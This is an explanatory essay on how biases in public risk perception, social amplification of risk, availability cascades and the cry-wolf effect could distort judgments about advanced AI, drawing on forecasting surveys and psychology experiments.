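# How biases in public risk perception could distort judgment about advanced AI

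## What counts as overreacting or underreacting to a risk?

Risk perception is people's sense of how likely a danger is and how bad it would be. It often differs from the technical estimates that engineers or epidemiologists make from records of past harm. Psychologists began to study this difference seriously in the 1970s, during disputes over nuclear power, and found that people fear some hazards that kill almost nobody and worry little about others that kill many.

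Some researchers and heads of AI companies warn that advanced AI could cause disasters as bad as human extinction. Advanced AI here means systems at or beyond the current frontier, including possible future systems more capable than people. Others think these warnings are overblown, or that they distract from harm AI already does. Few members of the public can check the technical arguments, so most will judge these warnings as they judge any others, using mental shortcuts and memories of earlier alarms. They might overreact by giving up a useful technology or paying for protection they do not need, or underreact by skipping precautions that were worth taking. Telling these errors apart requires a standard for a proportionate response, which weather forecasters have been working on for more than a century.

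### The four outcomes of a warning

The Japan Meteorological Agency (2023) sorts forecast results into the four usual categories. A hit is a warning followed by the event, and a false alarm is a warning with no event. A miss is a harmful event that came without a warning. A correct all-clear, which the agency calls a "correct rejection", is when there is no warning and no event.

In the 1880s John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps tried forecasting tornadoes, with these results:

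| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| Finley forecast none | 23 misses | 2,680 correct all-clears |

The false-alarm ratio is the share of all warnings that were false alarms:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

For Finley that is 72 / (28 + 72), or 72%. The formula leaves out correct all-clears, because counting them can make a poor forecaster of rare events look accurate. With them included, Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, nearly 97%. Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98% of the time while missing all 51 tornadoes. A commentator who predicts every January that no catastrophe will come this year can build up a similar record.

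### When acting is right although nothing happens

Any forecaster can lower the false-alarm ratio by warning less often, but will then miss more events. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a miss are so serious that forecasters may do well to over-predict fog on purpose and accept the false alarms.

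The cost-loss rule gives the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss it would prevent, and p the probability of the event. Taking the precaution costs C for certain, while going without it loses p × L on average. So the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

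Now suppose that protection costs 1, the loss it would prevent is 100 and the probability of that loss is 5%. The expected loss is 5, so acting is right, even though 95% of such warnings will be false alarms. Over 20 warnings, a person who always acts pays 20, while a person who never acts can expect to lose 100. At these stakes, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1%, and just above that threshold almost 99 in 100 warnings are false alarms. The larger the loss compared with the price of protection, the more false alarms a sensible policy will produce.

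People overreact to a risk when they pay more for protection than the expected loss it averts. They underreact when they pass up protection that costs less than the expected loss it would avert. In both cases, the expected loss depends on the probability that the evidence supported at the time. A household that pays for fire insurance for forty years and never has a fire therefore made a good decision, and a drunk driver who gets home safely made a bad one. Outcome bias is the habit of judging such decisions by how they turned out instead of by what the person deciding could have known.

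Outcomes are still evidence about whether a forecaster's probabilities were any good, but weaker evidence than they seem. If each of 20 separate warnings really has a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of such a run falls below 5% only when it reaches 59 warnings, and a critic then has decent statistical grounds for calling the forecasts too high.

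The rule assumes that the precaution averts the whole loss. If it averts only half, only half of p × L counts. False alarms may also do further harm by making people respond more weakly to the next warning (the cry-wolf effect). And two people who agree on the 5% can reasonably disagree about the cost of the precaution. If it cost 10 instead of 1, taking it would be the overreaction. Much of the argument about AI is of this kind, since restricting the technology would mean giving up some of its benefits, and people differ over how large those are. The rule is also harder to apply to extinction. An average over many warnings is little guide to a loss that can happen only once, and for anyone who treats the loss as infinite, any probability above zero, however weakly supported, justifies any expense.

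### How people size up a danger

Few people calculate expected harm when they judge a risk. In a method called the psychometric paradigm, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on scales such as how new, how voluntary and how deadly each one seemed, then looked for patterns in the ratings. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, described two clusters of qualities. A hazard scores high on the first, dread, if people feel they cannot control it, did not choose it, and could die from it in large numbers. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Dread was more closely linked than unfamiliarity to high ratings of risk and demands for strict regulation. Experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths much more closely than the public's did. Members of the League of Women Voters,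 an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th.

A scenario in which AI escapes human control has nearly every quality that raises dread, so people are likely to fear it more than its probability alone would warrant. A chatbot on a phone has almost none of these qualities, because people choose to use it, can close it, and grow used to it. This experience is likely to lower their fear of AI in general, and perhaps of later systems that share little with the chatbot except the name.

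Slovic also noticed that how strongly people react to an accident depends on what they think it signals. A train crash can kill many people but trouble few beyond their families, because people understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or in a genetics laboratory can cause uproar if people see it as a sign of worse to come. An AI incident with few victims could cause great alarm if people saw it as the first sign of systems slipping out of control, but very little if they saw it as one more software fault.

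The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe on the scale of the gravest warnings, which should lower people's estimates of the risk. Films about robot uprisings may raise those estimates by making a catastrophe easier to imagine, and a vivid incident in the news will raise them for a while.

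The affect heuristic is a tendency to let a general liking or dislike settle separate questions about risk and benefit. Someone who enjoys using AI will tend to rate it both useful and safe, and someone who resents it will tend to rate it useless and dangerous, so the direction of the bias depends on the prevailing mood. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 statements, from a pool of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. In both groups, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and about −0.30 among the experts. The affect heuristic would produce correlations like these, but they cannot prove that feeling drove both ratings.

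People are also insensitive to scale, so their concern grows far more slowly than the number of victims. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters considered two sizes of AI disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The second death threshold is more than ten million times the first. A reader who finds both disasters equally "terrible" will pay too little attention to the larger or too much to the smaller.

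Some of what looks like overreaction or underreaction reflects people's values rather than an error. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, which introduced a widely used framework for how societies magnify or play down dangers, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) objected to treating probability times magnitude as the whole of risk. By that measure, a frequent small harm and a rare enormous one count the same if their products match. Most people disagree, and they also care whether those exposed had a choice and whether the burden falls fairly. These are value judgments, so they can't be refuted with death rates. Beliefs about how likely an event is can be factually wrong, but identifying the error requires knowing roughly what the probability is.

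### Why AI has no agreed yardstick

Experts on X-rays or tornadoes can draw on long records. No such record exists for the gravest AI risks. The usual substitute is to ask people who know the technology, but their answers differ widely.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Elsewhere in the survey, wording changed the answers a good deal. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116, although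 the two questions ask nearly the same thing.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Grace and colleagues can reply that several differently worded questions gave medians of 5% or 10%, but all of those questions mentioned extinction, so their agreement does not really answer the objection.

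*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the latest large survey of AI researchers, analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 and included an open question about what worried each researcher most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and only 3% named existential risk. This may be consistent with the 2023 results, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already here. The response rate was 7.6%, so the respondents may not be typical of AI researchers.

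Forecasts of specific events vary just as widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) traced about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. One question was whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of the problems in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". Calling the 30% forecasts foolish for that reason alone would be outcome bias, since events with a 30% chance happen often. Still, the solution came 14 years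 before the deadline, which is some reason to think the more cautious experts underestimated the pace of AI progress.

Differing definitions of catastrophe widen the spread of expert estimates further. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave only a 1% chance that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if AI advanced rapidly. The two panels' definitions probably account for much of that difference.

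The gap between the public and the experts is therefore hard to interpret. On a scale from −100 to +100, the German public in the study by Brauner and colleagues put the average risk of the AI statements at 35, and the experts put it at 19. The public rated the average benefit at −5 and the experts at +15. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk in the experts' overall verdicts, and about twice as much in the public's. The public also thought it much more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or slip out of human control, as one would expect if dread were influencing its ratings. But the experts were a convenience sample, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and 11 of the 119 reported only basic knowledge of AI.

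O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar difference in overall outlook: 9% of AI researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. The two groups largely agreed about the harms, and both put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. They disagreed about the benefits, and 36% of the public saw no way AI could improve people's lives. People who have made a career in AI may well know more about its uses, but they also have reasons to think well of it. Researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much.

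The gap between the public and experts reverses when the question is about a serious accident. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, said 70%, while the public said 35%. If expert opinion is the standard, the public overreacts to AI in general but underestimates the chance of a serious accident.

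Some writers have inferred from low expert estimates of a risk that the public is wrong to fear it. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard et al., 2024) cited estimates of human extinction from AI of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, called the threat low, and then asked what drives public fear, giving lack of education about AI as a leading answer. Two of its three authors worked at the AI firm Holistic AI. The inference ignores the cost-loss rule, under which a 3% chance of losing everything would justify a large outlay on any precaution that worked. A person who worries about that chance need not have misunderstood anything. The two estimates also differ eightfold, so it is unclear which one the public is supposed to have got wrong.

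Judgments can be firmer when forecasts will soon be tested. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports estimates of when AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median estimate was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026, which is less than two doublings short of eight. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% success is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% measure grows at anything like that rate, the public's date is about a decade too late, and the experts' date is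 also too late.

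## How does a society magnify or play down a warning?

Few people have read a forecasting survey or a technical report on AI. Most hear about its risks from journalists, campaigners, politicians and friends, any of whom may make a danger sound larger or smaller than it sounded to them. The best-known account of this process is the social amplification of risk framework, which Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. In this framework, a warning can grow stronger as people and institutions pass it on, which is called social amplification, or weaker, which is called social attenuation.

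### From an event to a public response

The framework's central metaphor is a stereo receiver. A risk signal, meaning any event, report or statement from which people infer something about a danger, goes in, and a public response comes out. In between are amplification stations, the people and institutions that receive a signal, change it and pass it on, including anyone who hears a warning and repeats it. Kasperson and colleagues list the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and networks of friends and colleagues.

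Amplification happens in two stages, and the first is the transfer of information. Its effect depends on how much information there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols come with it (mushroom clouds, in the case of nuclear power). A large volume of coverage can raise concern even when the coverage is balanced, because reassurance does not cancel alarm. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Open disagreement among experts should also raise concern if people already fear the hazard, since it suggests that nobody understands the hazard. But disagreement could equally give people who would rather not worry a reason to stop listening, and the framework cannot predict which will happen.

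In the second stage, society responds. People interpret the information through mental shortcuts and the values of their own group, political factions take sides, and a place or product may acquire a stigma that outlasts the event. People also react to what they think the event signals, as Slovic had noticed, and Kasperson and colleagues gave five examples of events with a high "signal value":

| Event | What people may infer |
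|---|---|
| Scientists report that chlorofluorocarbons are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged |
| Regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are concealing the risks |
| Pollution spreads beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control |
| Scientists dispute whether a health study is valid | The experts do not understand the hazard |
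| Regulators say a contaminant poses very low risks compared with other things | The managers do not care about the people who will be harmed |

All of these events can happen without a known casualty, and most have obvious counterparts in AI. The last row gives officials reason to doubt that comparisons will calm people.

The framework also divides each person's response into seven steps, which a case from the 1988 paper can illustrate. Switzerland had recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. A hypothetical shopper in Paris notices this story among dozens of others (filtering) and takes it to mean that the cheese can make people ill (decoding). She remembers a bout of food poisoning, which makes another seem likely (drawing inferences). She decides that producers should not take such chances (attaching values), and her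 friends tell her they have thrown their cheese away (checking with peers). She resolves to avoid the cheese (forming an intention) and buys Camembert (acting).

French producers at first celebrated their Swiss rivals' trouble, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, whoever had made it. Kasperson and colleagues compare such secondary effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The effects can spread to a whole industry and then to other technologies, as lost sales, higher insurance costs, stricter regulation or a general loss of trust. They can even change the physical danger. In response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

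Researchers have done less work on ripples between technologies. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Cox and colleagues went back to discussions among members of the British public about new ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants kept bringing up fracking, a method of extracting gas that had caused a bitter controversy in Britain. They often said "But they told us it was safe", and this made people doubt assurances about carbon removal, even though it has no direct connection to fracking. If AI follows this pattern, one company's broken promise could also make people trust its competitors less.

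### How dangers get played down

Every step that can strengthen a signal can also weaken it. Kasperson and colleagues gave examples of this attenuation: radon in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (highly carcinogenic substances that can occur in peanut butter). The public took relatively little interest in these hazards, although all were well documented.

The 1988 paper offers less explanation of why societies play down some risks, but the qualities that determine how much people dread a hazard suggest some reasons. Radon is an invisible gas that seeps out of the ground, so there is no culprit to blame and nothing to photograph. Smokers choose to smoke, and the deaths come decades later and one at a time. A driver who leaves the belt off nearly always arrives safely, and each trip seems to confirm that the belt was unnecessary. People also have to play down some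 risks, because nobody could get through the day while attending to every hazard.

A risk can be played down before the public hears about it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were intensely worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, even though it knew that leaded gasoline emissions were another significant source of exposure. Reporters and politicians therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air, and public concern that magnified one part of the danger helped hide another.

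News about one danger can also crowd out news about others. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, collected 271,854 articles about risk that 17 US news outlets published between January 2000 and July 2021. Most earlier studies had followed coverage of a single scare, so they could not show what the press neglected in the meantime. Bryce and colleagues found that when COVID-19 arrived, the total amount of risk news grew by 72%, but the opioid crisis and women's health received less attention. A reader who judged dangers by how often they appeared in the news would have wrongly concluded that opioids had become safer.

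Cantor and colleagues, whose work the 2022 restatement summarises, found that the public response to the opioid crisis stayed muted for years, until about 2011, despite growing warning signs, and that this attenuation allowed the crisis to become a national emergency. They also found that the framework pays too little attention to economic incentives. This is a serious gap for AI, where companies stand to lose sales if customers become frightened, although the heads of some of them have issued warnings themselves.

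Experiments show that reassurance can spread faster than warnings even when nobody profits from it. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, researchers connected people in networks where a "disaster" might or might not strike, and let them send "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbours. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals whether or not a disaster was coming. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, groups played several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. People seem to have learned from experience to pass warnings on. A society facing a new kind of disaster would lack that experience, as the first-round players did.

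### Amplified compared with what?

Saying that society attenuates the danger of radon, or amplifies a cheese scare, implies that some other level of concern would have been right. Yet Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that there is "no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk". They suggested that amplification can correct technical estimates by bringing in harms those estimates leave out, such as lost trust and damaged communities. But they also described attenuation as a source of "underestimation and underresponse", which seems to assume that there is a true level of risk to underestimate.

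The sociologists Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised objections of this kind in the same year, and critics still raise them. *It was like the Titanic*, a James Hutton Institute blog post by a risk researcher, argues that the framework supplies no benchmark. An analyst can count how often people on Twitter mention the Zika virus, but nothing in the framework determines how many mentions are too many. People tend to agree only after disaster has struck or passed by. The post cites London's Grenfell Tower, where people agreed only after the fire that the danger had gone unnoticed. It adds that the metaphor does not fit neglected risks, which may become more dangerous *because* they get little attention.

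Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, identify two assumptions that users of the framework tend to make without defending them. The first is that someone, usually an expert, knows the right level of concern, and the second is that the public should trust that person. People who make both assumptions tend to treat any disagreement with experts as a defect in the public. In their 2022 restatement, Kasperson and colleagues respond to Rayner's criticism by pointing to work by Busby, Duckett and others, who study how people come to see one another's reactions as exaggerated or complacent, without deciding who is correct. This research programme is coherent, but it does not establish whether the public has misjudged a danger.

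The argument that no "true" risk exists is much more convincing about values than about probabilities. The number of lung cancers that radon causes does not depend on how many articles newspapers print about it. Where good records exist, analysts can compare public beliefs about such numbers with the evidence, so "bias" has a clear meaning.

Where no such records exist, as with the gravest AI risks, we can still ask what changed people's beliefs. Suppose concern about AI doubled because a quiet month left room for more stories about it, although nobody had learned anything new. Or suppose it halved because a war filled the front pages. In both cases, something other than evidence would have changed people's minds, which is a bias whatever the true probability of disaster. This test can show that public judgment is unreliable, but not whether people are too worried or not worried enough.

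### Believing a danger because others do

Other people's alarm can be evidence of danger, since they may know something. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how this reasonable assumption can mislead people. In an availability cascade, people voice a belief, which makes it seem more plausible to others, who then voice it too. Each repetition makes the belief easier to call to mind, and people find it more plausible for that reason, through the availability heuristic.

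According to Kuran and Sunstein, two motives drive the process. The first is informational. People who know little about a subject learn from what others appear to believe. In a standard example from economics, a new chemical is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each resident of a town has a private clue that is right two times out of three. The residents speak in turn, and each hears everyone who spoke before. If the first two say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own clue points to "safe", because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand residents may agree on the strength of two clues. If the chemical is safe, the chance that the first two clues are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine.

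The second motive is reputational. People who privately doubt the danger may say they fear it to stay on good terms with their neighbours, which makes doubt look rarer than it is. The same pressures can suppress a warning. An engineer at a company full of optimists has reason to keep quiet about a worry, as does a newcomer with doubts in a group devoted to preventing AI disasters. The number of people who express a view about AI is therefore weak evidence for it, unless they reached it independently.

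Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to set off such cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and accept that their campaigns sometimes do good. As safeguards, Kuran and Sunstein proposed insulating civil servants from mass demands for new regulation and giving the public an accessible database of scientific findings on risks. Both proposals work best where the science is fairly settled. Insulating officials from baseless panics also insulates them from justified ones, and a database could contain little about the probability of an AI catastrophe except that experts disagree.

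### What happens to a message as people pass it on

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to separate the effect of retelling a warning from everything else happening at the time. Psychologists have isolated the effect of retelling with diffusion chains, in which each person passes a message to the next, as in the children's whispering game. These experiments also avoid part of the benchmark problem, because the researchers know exactly what the first person read.

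In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent, and discussed it with the second, who then talked to the third, and so on. The researchers broke the conversations down into 61 possible pieces of information. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen reached the second person and three reached the last, all in altered form. People in the chain also added seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end.

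Two chains could also start from the same articles and end with few facts in common. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from another chain's first conversation, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%.

The tone of the message lasted better than its content. Favourable statements about triclosan disappeared faster than unfavourable ones, so the share of unfavourable statements grew. People also bent the message towards their own opinion. Those who thought triclosan risky tended to drop the good news, and those who thought it safe tended to do the reverse, although this link was modest (a correlation of 0.25). The message in turn changed its hearers, roughly according to this formula:

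new risk perception = old risk perception + s × (share of negative statements − old risk perception)

Risk perception here runs from 0 to 1, and s measures how far people move towards what they hear. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated s at 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.58.

They then used this rule to simulate longer chains. A neutral message soon became alarming in a worried group and reassuring in a relaxed one. After 50 retellings, most messages had become strongly negative or strongly positive, and even a neutral message in a neutral group could end up at either extreme by chance. The simulation that reproduced the experiment's results gave people an average starting risk perception of 0.65. The experiment's drift towards bad news may therefore partly reflect a group that was already uneasy about triclosan,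 and it doesn't necessarily show that bad news always travels better.

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested whether messages drift further toward the negative when their subject is more dreaded. The experiment assigned 154 people to write about either nuclear energy, the more dreaded subject, or food additives, with seven chains for each. The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced dangers against advantages, then wrote a message for the next person. Overall, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear energy chains but not along the food additive chains. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two rates of increase, so the experiment is better evidence that people say more negative things about dreaded subjects than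 that each retelling adds more alarm when the subject is dreaded.

After the fifth person, Jagiello and Hills split every chain in two. In one branch the sixth person received the original articles along with the latest message, and in the other only the message. People who received the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% in the other branch. But they did not write significantly less negatively about nuclear energy. They mostly seem to have used the articles to find better facts to support the negative message they had just received.

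With only seven chains on each subject, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the articles. The participants were also young, averaging about 22 or 23, and had surely heard of Chernobyl beforehand. Prior knowledge did help somewhat, as people who knew more about their subject passed on fewer negative statements and were less swayed by alarming messages. This suggests it's better to inform people before a scare than during one, though knowledgeable people may differ from others in ways besides their knowledge.

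A social network is much more complex than a chain in which everyone hears one message from one person. In their 2022 restatement, Kasperson and colleagues added social media to the list of stations and noted that ripples can now cross the world in minutes. They question whether amplification by algorithm is still "social", because platforms choose what to show people and profit from posts that provoke outrage. They also cite evidence that social media can amplify and attenuate the same risk at once, among different audiences. Emotion does not always increase alarm, and in an experiment they describe, people under stress reported less concern about a hypothetical risk and played it down when they passed it on. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports this effect.

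### Has this happened with AI?

Researchers who applied the framework to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018 found that people mostly associated AI's risks with threats to human existence. This association became popular after the last quarter of 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind. Public statements by experts, rather than actual disasters, drove it.

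This fits the framework awkwardly. Kasperson and colleagues expected scientists to be among the first to process news of a hazard, but they defined the events that start the process as manifestations of the risk, such as accidents or discoveries of pollution. With AI, the warnings came first, and experts both issued and amplified them. Public concern that begins this way depends heavily on who the public thinks the experts are and why they are speaking. It could also fade if the experts fell silent or lost their standing, even if the technology did not change. The study cannot show how far most people shared the concern, since Twitter's users are not a cross-section of the public and people can post about a danger without believing in it.

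Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, looked for amplification in South Korea after the launch of ChatGPT. They collected 56,468 news articles that mentioned generative AI, published on the portal Naver between January 2023 and June 2024, and 68,393 reader comments, taking up to ten of the most-liked per article. They used software to sort the text into topics. The largest topics in the news were business uses, robots and semiconductor companies. Commenters talked most about short selling of shares and smartphones, and less about game regulation and cryptocurrency losses.

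To compare the risks in the articles and the comments, Kim and Jung turned the topics of each and the definitions of 22 known risks of generative AI into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then scored how closely the topic and risk vectors pointed in the same direction, where 1 means exactly the same direction and 0 means no relation. Cybersecurity scored highest in the articles, at 0.576, and misuse scored highest in the comments, at 0.507. Jobs and leaks of sensitive information were among the top five risks in the comments but not in the articles. Kim and Jung concluded that the media had amplified the risks of AI but that this had only limited influence on what the public discussed.

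The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Misuse, disruption of industries and governance were in the top five on both sides. Kim and Jung treat scores below 0.5 as not meaningful, but jobs scored only 0.483 and leaks 0.482 in the comments. The scores also measure how closely a text's subject matches a risk, so a comment dismissing the danger of job losses could score as high as one expressing fear of them. The list of 22 risks did not include human extinction, so the study has little bearing on the most serious warnings.

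Commenters are also an unusual group. Bearth and Siegrist cite a rule of thumb that 1% of people online create content, 9% edit it and 90% only watch. Silent readers may have absorbed more from the news than the comments suggest. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, an experiment on AI health advice, supports that possibility. People who saw media content that stressed the risks rated the danger higher than people who saw content that stressed the benefits. Which content they saw accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings that the experiment's other factors did not explain. Media coverage can evidently change how people see AI when an experimenter puts it in front of them, but on a news site they can skip the article, or read it and discuss their shares instead.

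### What the framework can and cannot predict

Kasperson and colleagues hoped in 1988 that their framework would grow into a theory of why some risks become public controversies and others do not. In 2022 Kasperson and colleagues described it as "a conceptual framework and not a theory" and did not claim it could predict social outcomes. Bearth and Siegrist go further and argue that nobody can test it as a whole, because it combines metaphors with too many factors that depend on one another.

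Bearth and Siegrist recount that after the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant, German and Swiss coverage emphasised what the accident meant for nuclear plants at home, while the French and British media concentrated on the tsunami. The event and the technology were the same, so their features alone would not have been enough to predict how each country would respond. The differences in coverage may have shaped public opinion in these countries, or journalists may have been reflecting existing attitudes.

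The framework also usually starts from dramatic events, which account for little of the news about risk. Bryce and colleagues counted an event as a major signal only if it produced at least two days of abnormally heavy coverage within 30 days, with 15 or more stories on each day. Fourteen events in two decades qualified, and they accounted for about 3% of the articles. Only one, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, was in the technology category. Coverage of the later events lasted from 2 to 169 days, so even a major signal may hold attention only briefly. The researchers chose this threshold themselves, and a lower one would have produced more events, but much of what people read about risk still appears without a crisis.

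An analyst could use the framework to explain either public panic about AI or public indifference to it. Dread should amplify warnings of an AI catastrophe. But such a catastrophe also resembles systemic risks, such as those that spread through connected economies or ecosystems. In the same journal issue as the 2022 restatement, Schweizer and colleagues found that the public generally plays down systemic risks because they seem remote and ambiguous and because people do not trust the scientific assessments of them.

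Some parts of the framework do yield testable predictions. If the chain experiments are a good guide, people who retell a warning about AI will lose most of its details but keep its tone. The same report should grow more alarming in a group that already fears AI and more reassuring in a group that does not, driving the two further apart. Researchers could test this by following reports of one AI incident through both groups, provided they had measured each group's beliefs beforehand.

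## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Under the cost-loss rule, a sensible policy for very large losses will produce many false alarms. If each one made people less willing to act on the next warning (the cry-wolf effect), the policy could undermine itself. Someone who expected an AI disaster would then have a reason to stay silent until the evidence was strong, and might give the warning too late.

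The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested this old idea in the laboratory and published the results in a 1984 book, *Cry Wolf*. According to the magazine Nautilus, he threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled them, and found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy. Researchers who built on the book added that people who no longer trust a system grow complacent and fail to take shelter or leave. *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes, 2006) repeats the objection that the experiments left out the news media and other people, whom anyone outside a laboratory would consult.

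Tornado warnings in the United States offer the best test outside the laboratory. The National Weather Service advises people to shelter as soon as they receive one, but about three quarters of its tornado warnings are false alarms.

### Deaths where false alarms are common

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, areas with a ratio one standard deviation higher had 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

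Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found the same pattern while working out how much weather radars are worth. Their model of tornadoes from 1998 to 2017 includes these terms:

ln(expected casualties) = 0.579 × past false-alarm ratio − 0.815 × warning + other terms

Here "warning" is 1 if forecasters warned of the tornado and 0 if not. The other terms cover the tornado's energy, the number of people in its path and the share of them living in mobile homes. Raising the past false-alarm ratio from 60% to 80% multiplies expected casualties by e^(0.579 × 0.2), or about 1.12. Issuing a warning multiplies them by e^(−0.815), or about 0.44. On these figures, a warning reduces expected casualties by far more than the higher false-alarm ratio increases them.

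When Cho and Kurdzo used only the tornadoes since October 2007, the false-alarm coefficient barely changed, at 0.622. None of those tornadoes were in Simmons and Sutter's data, so a chance pattern in one set of tornadoes is unlikely to explain both results.

But neither team observed whether anyone took shelter. Cho and Kurdzo also found that the false-alarm ratio tends to be higher where radar shows storms in less detail. Warnings in those places may have other flaws, such as arriving later, which could lead to more deaths even if residents trusted every warning. Researchers have to ask people what they did to distinguish the effects of distrust from those of poorer warnings.

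### What people say they did

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, finishing within about a month of each event. For every ten-point rise in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action fell by about 18%. The odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, fell by about 39%.

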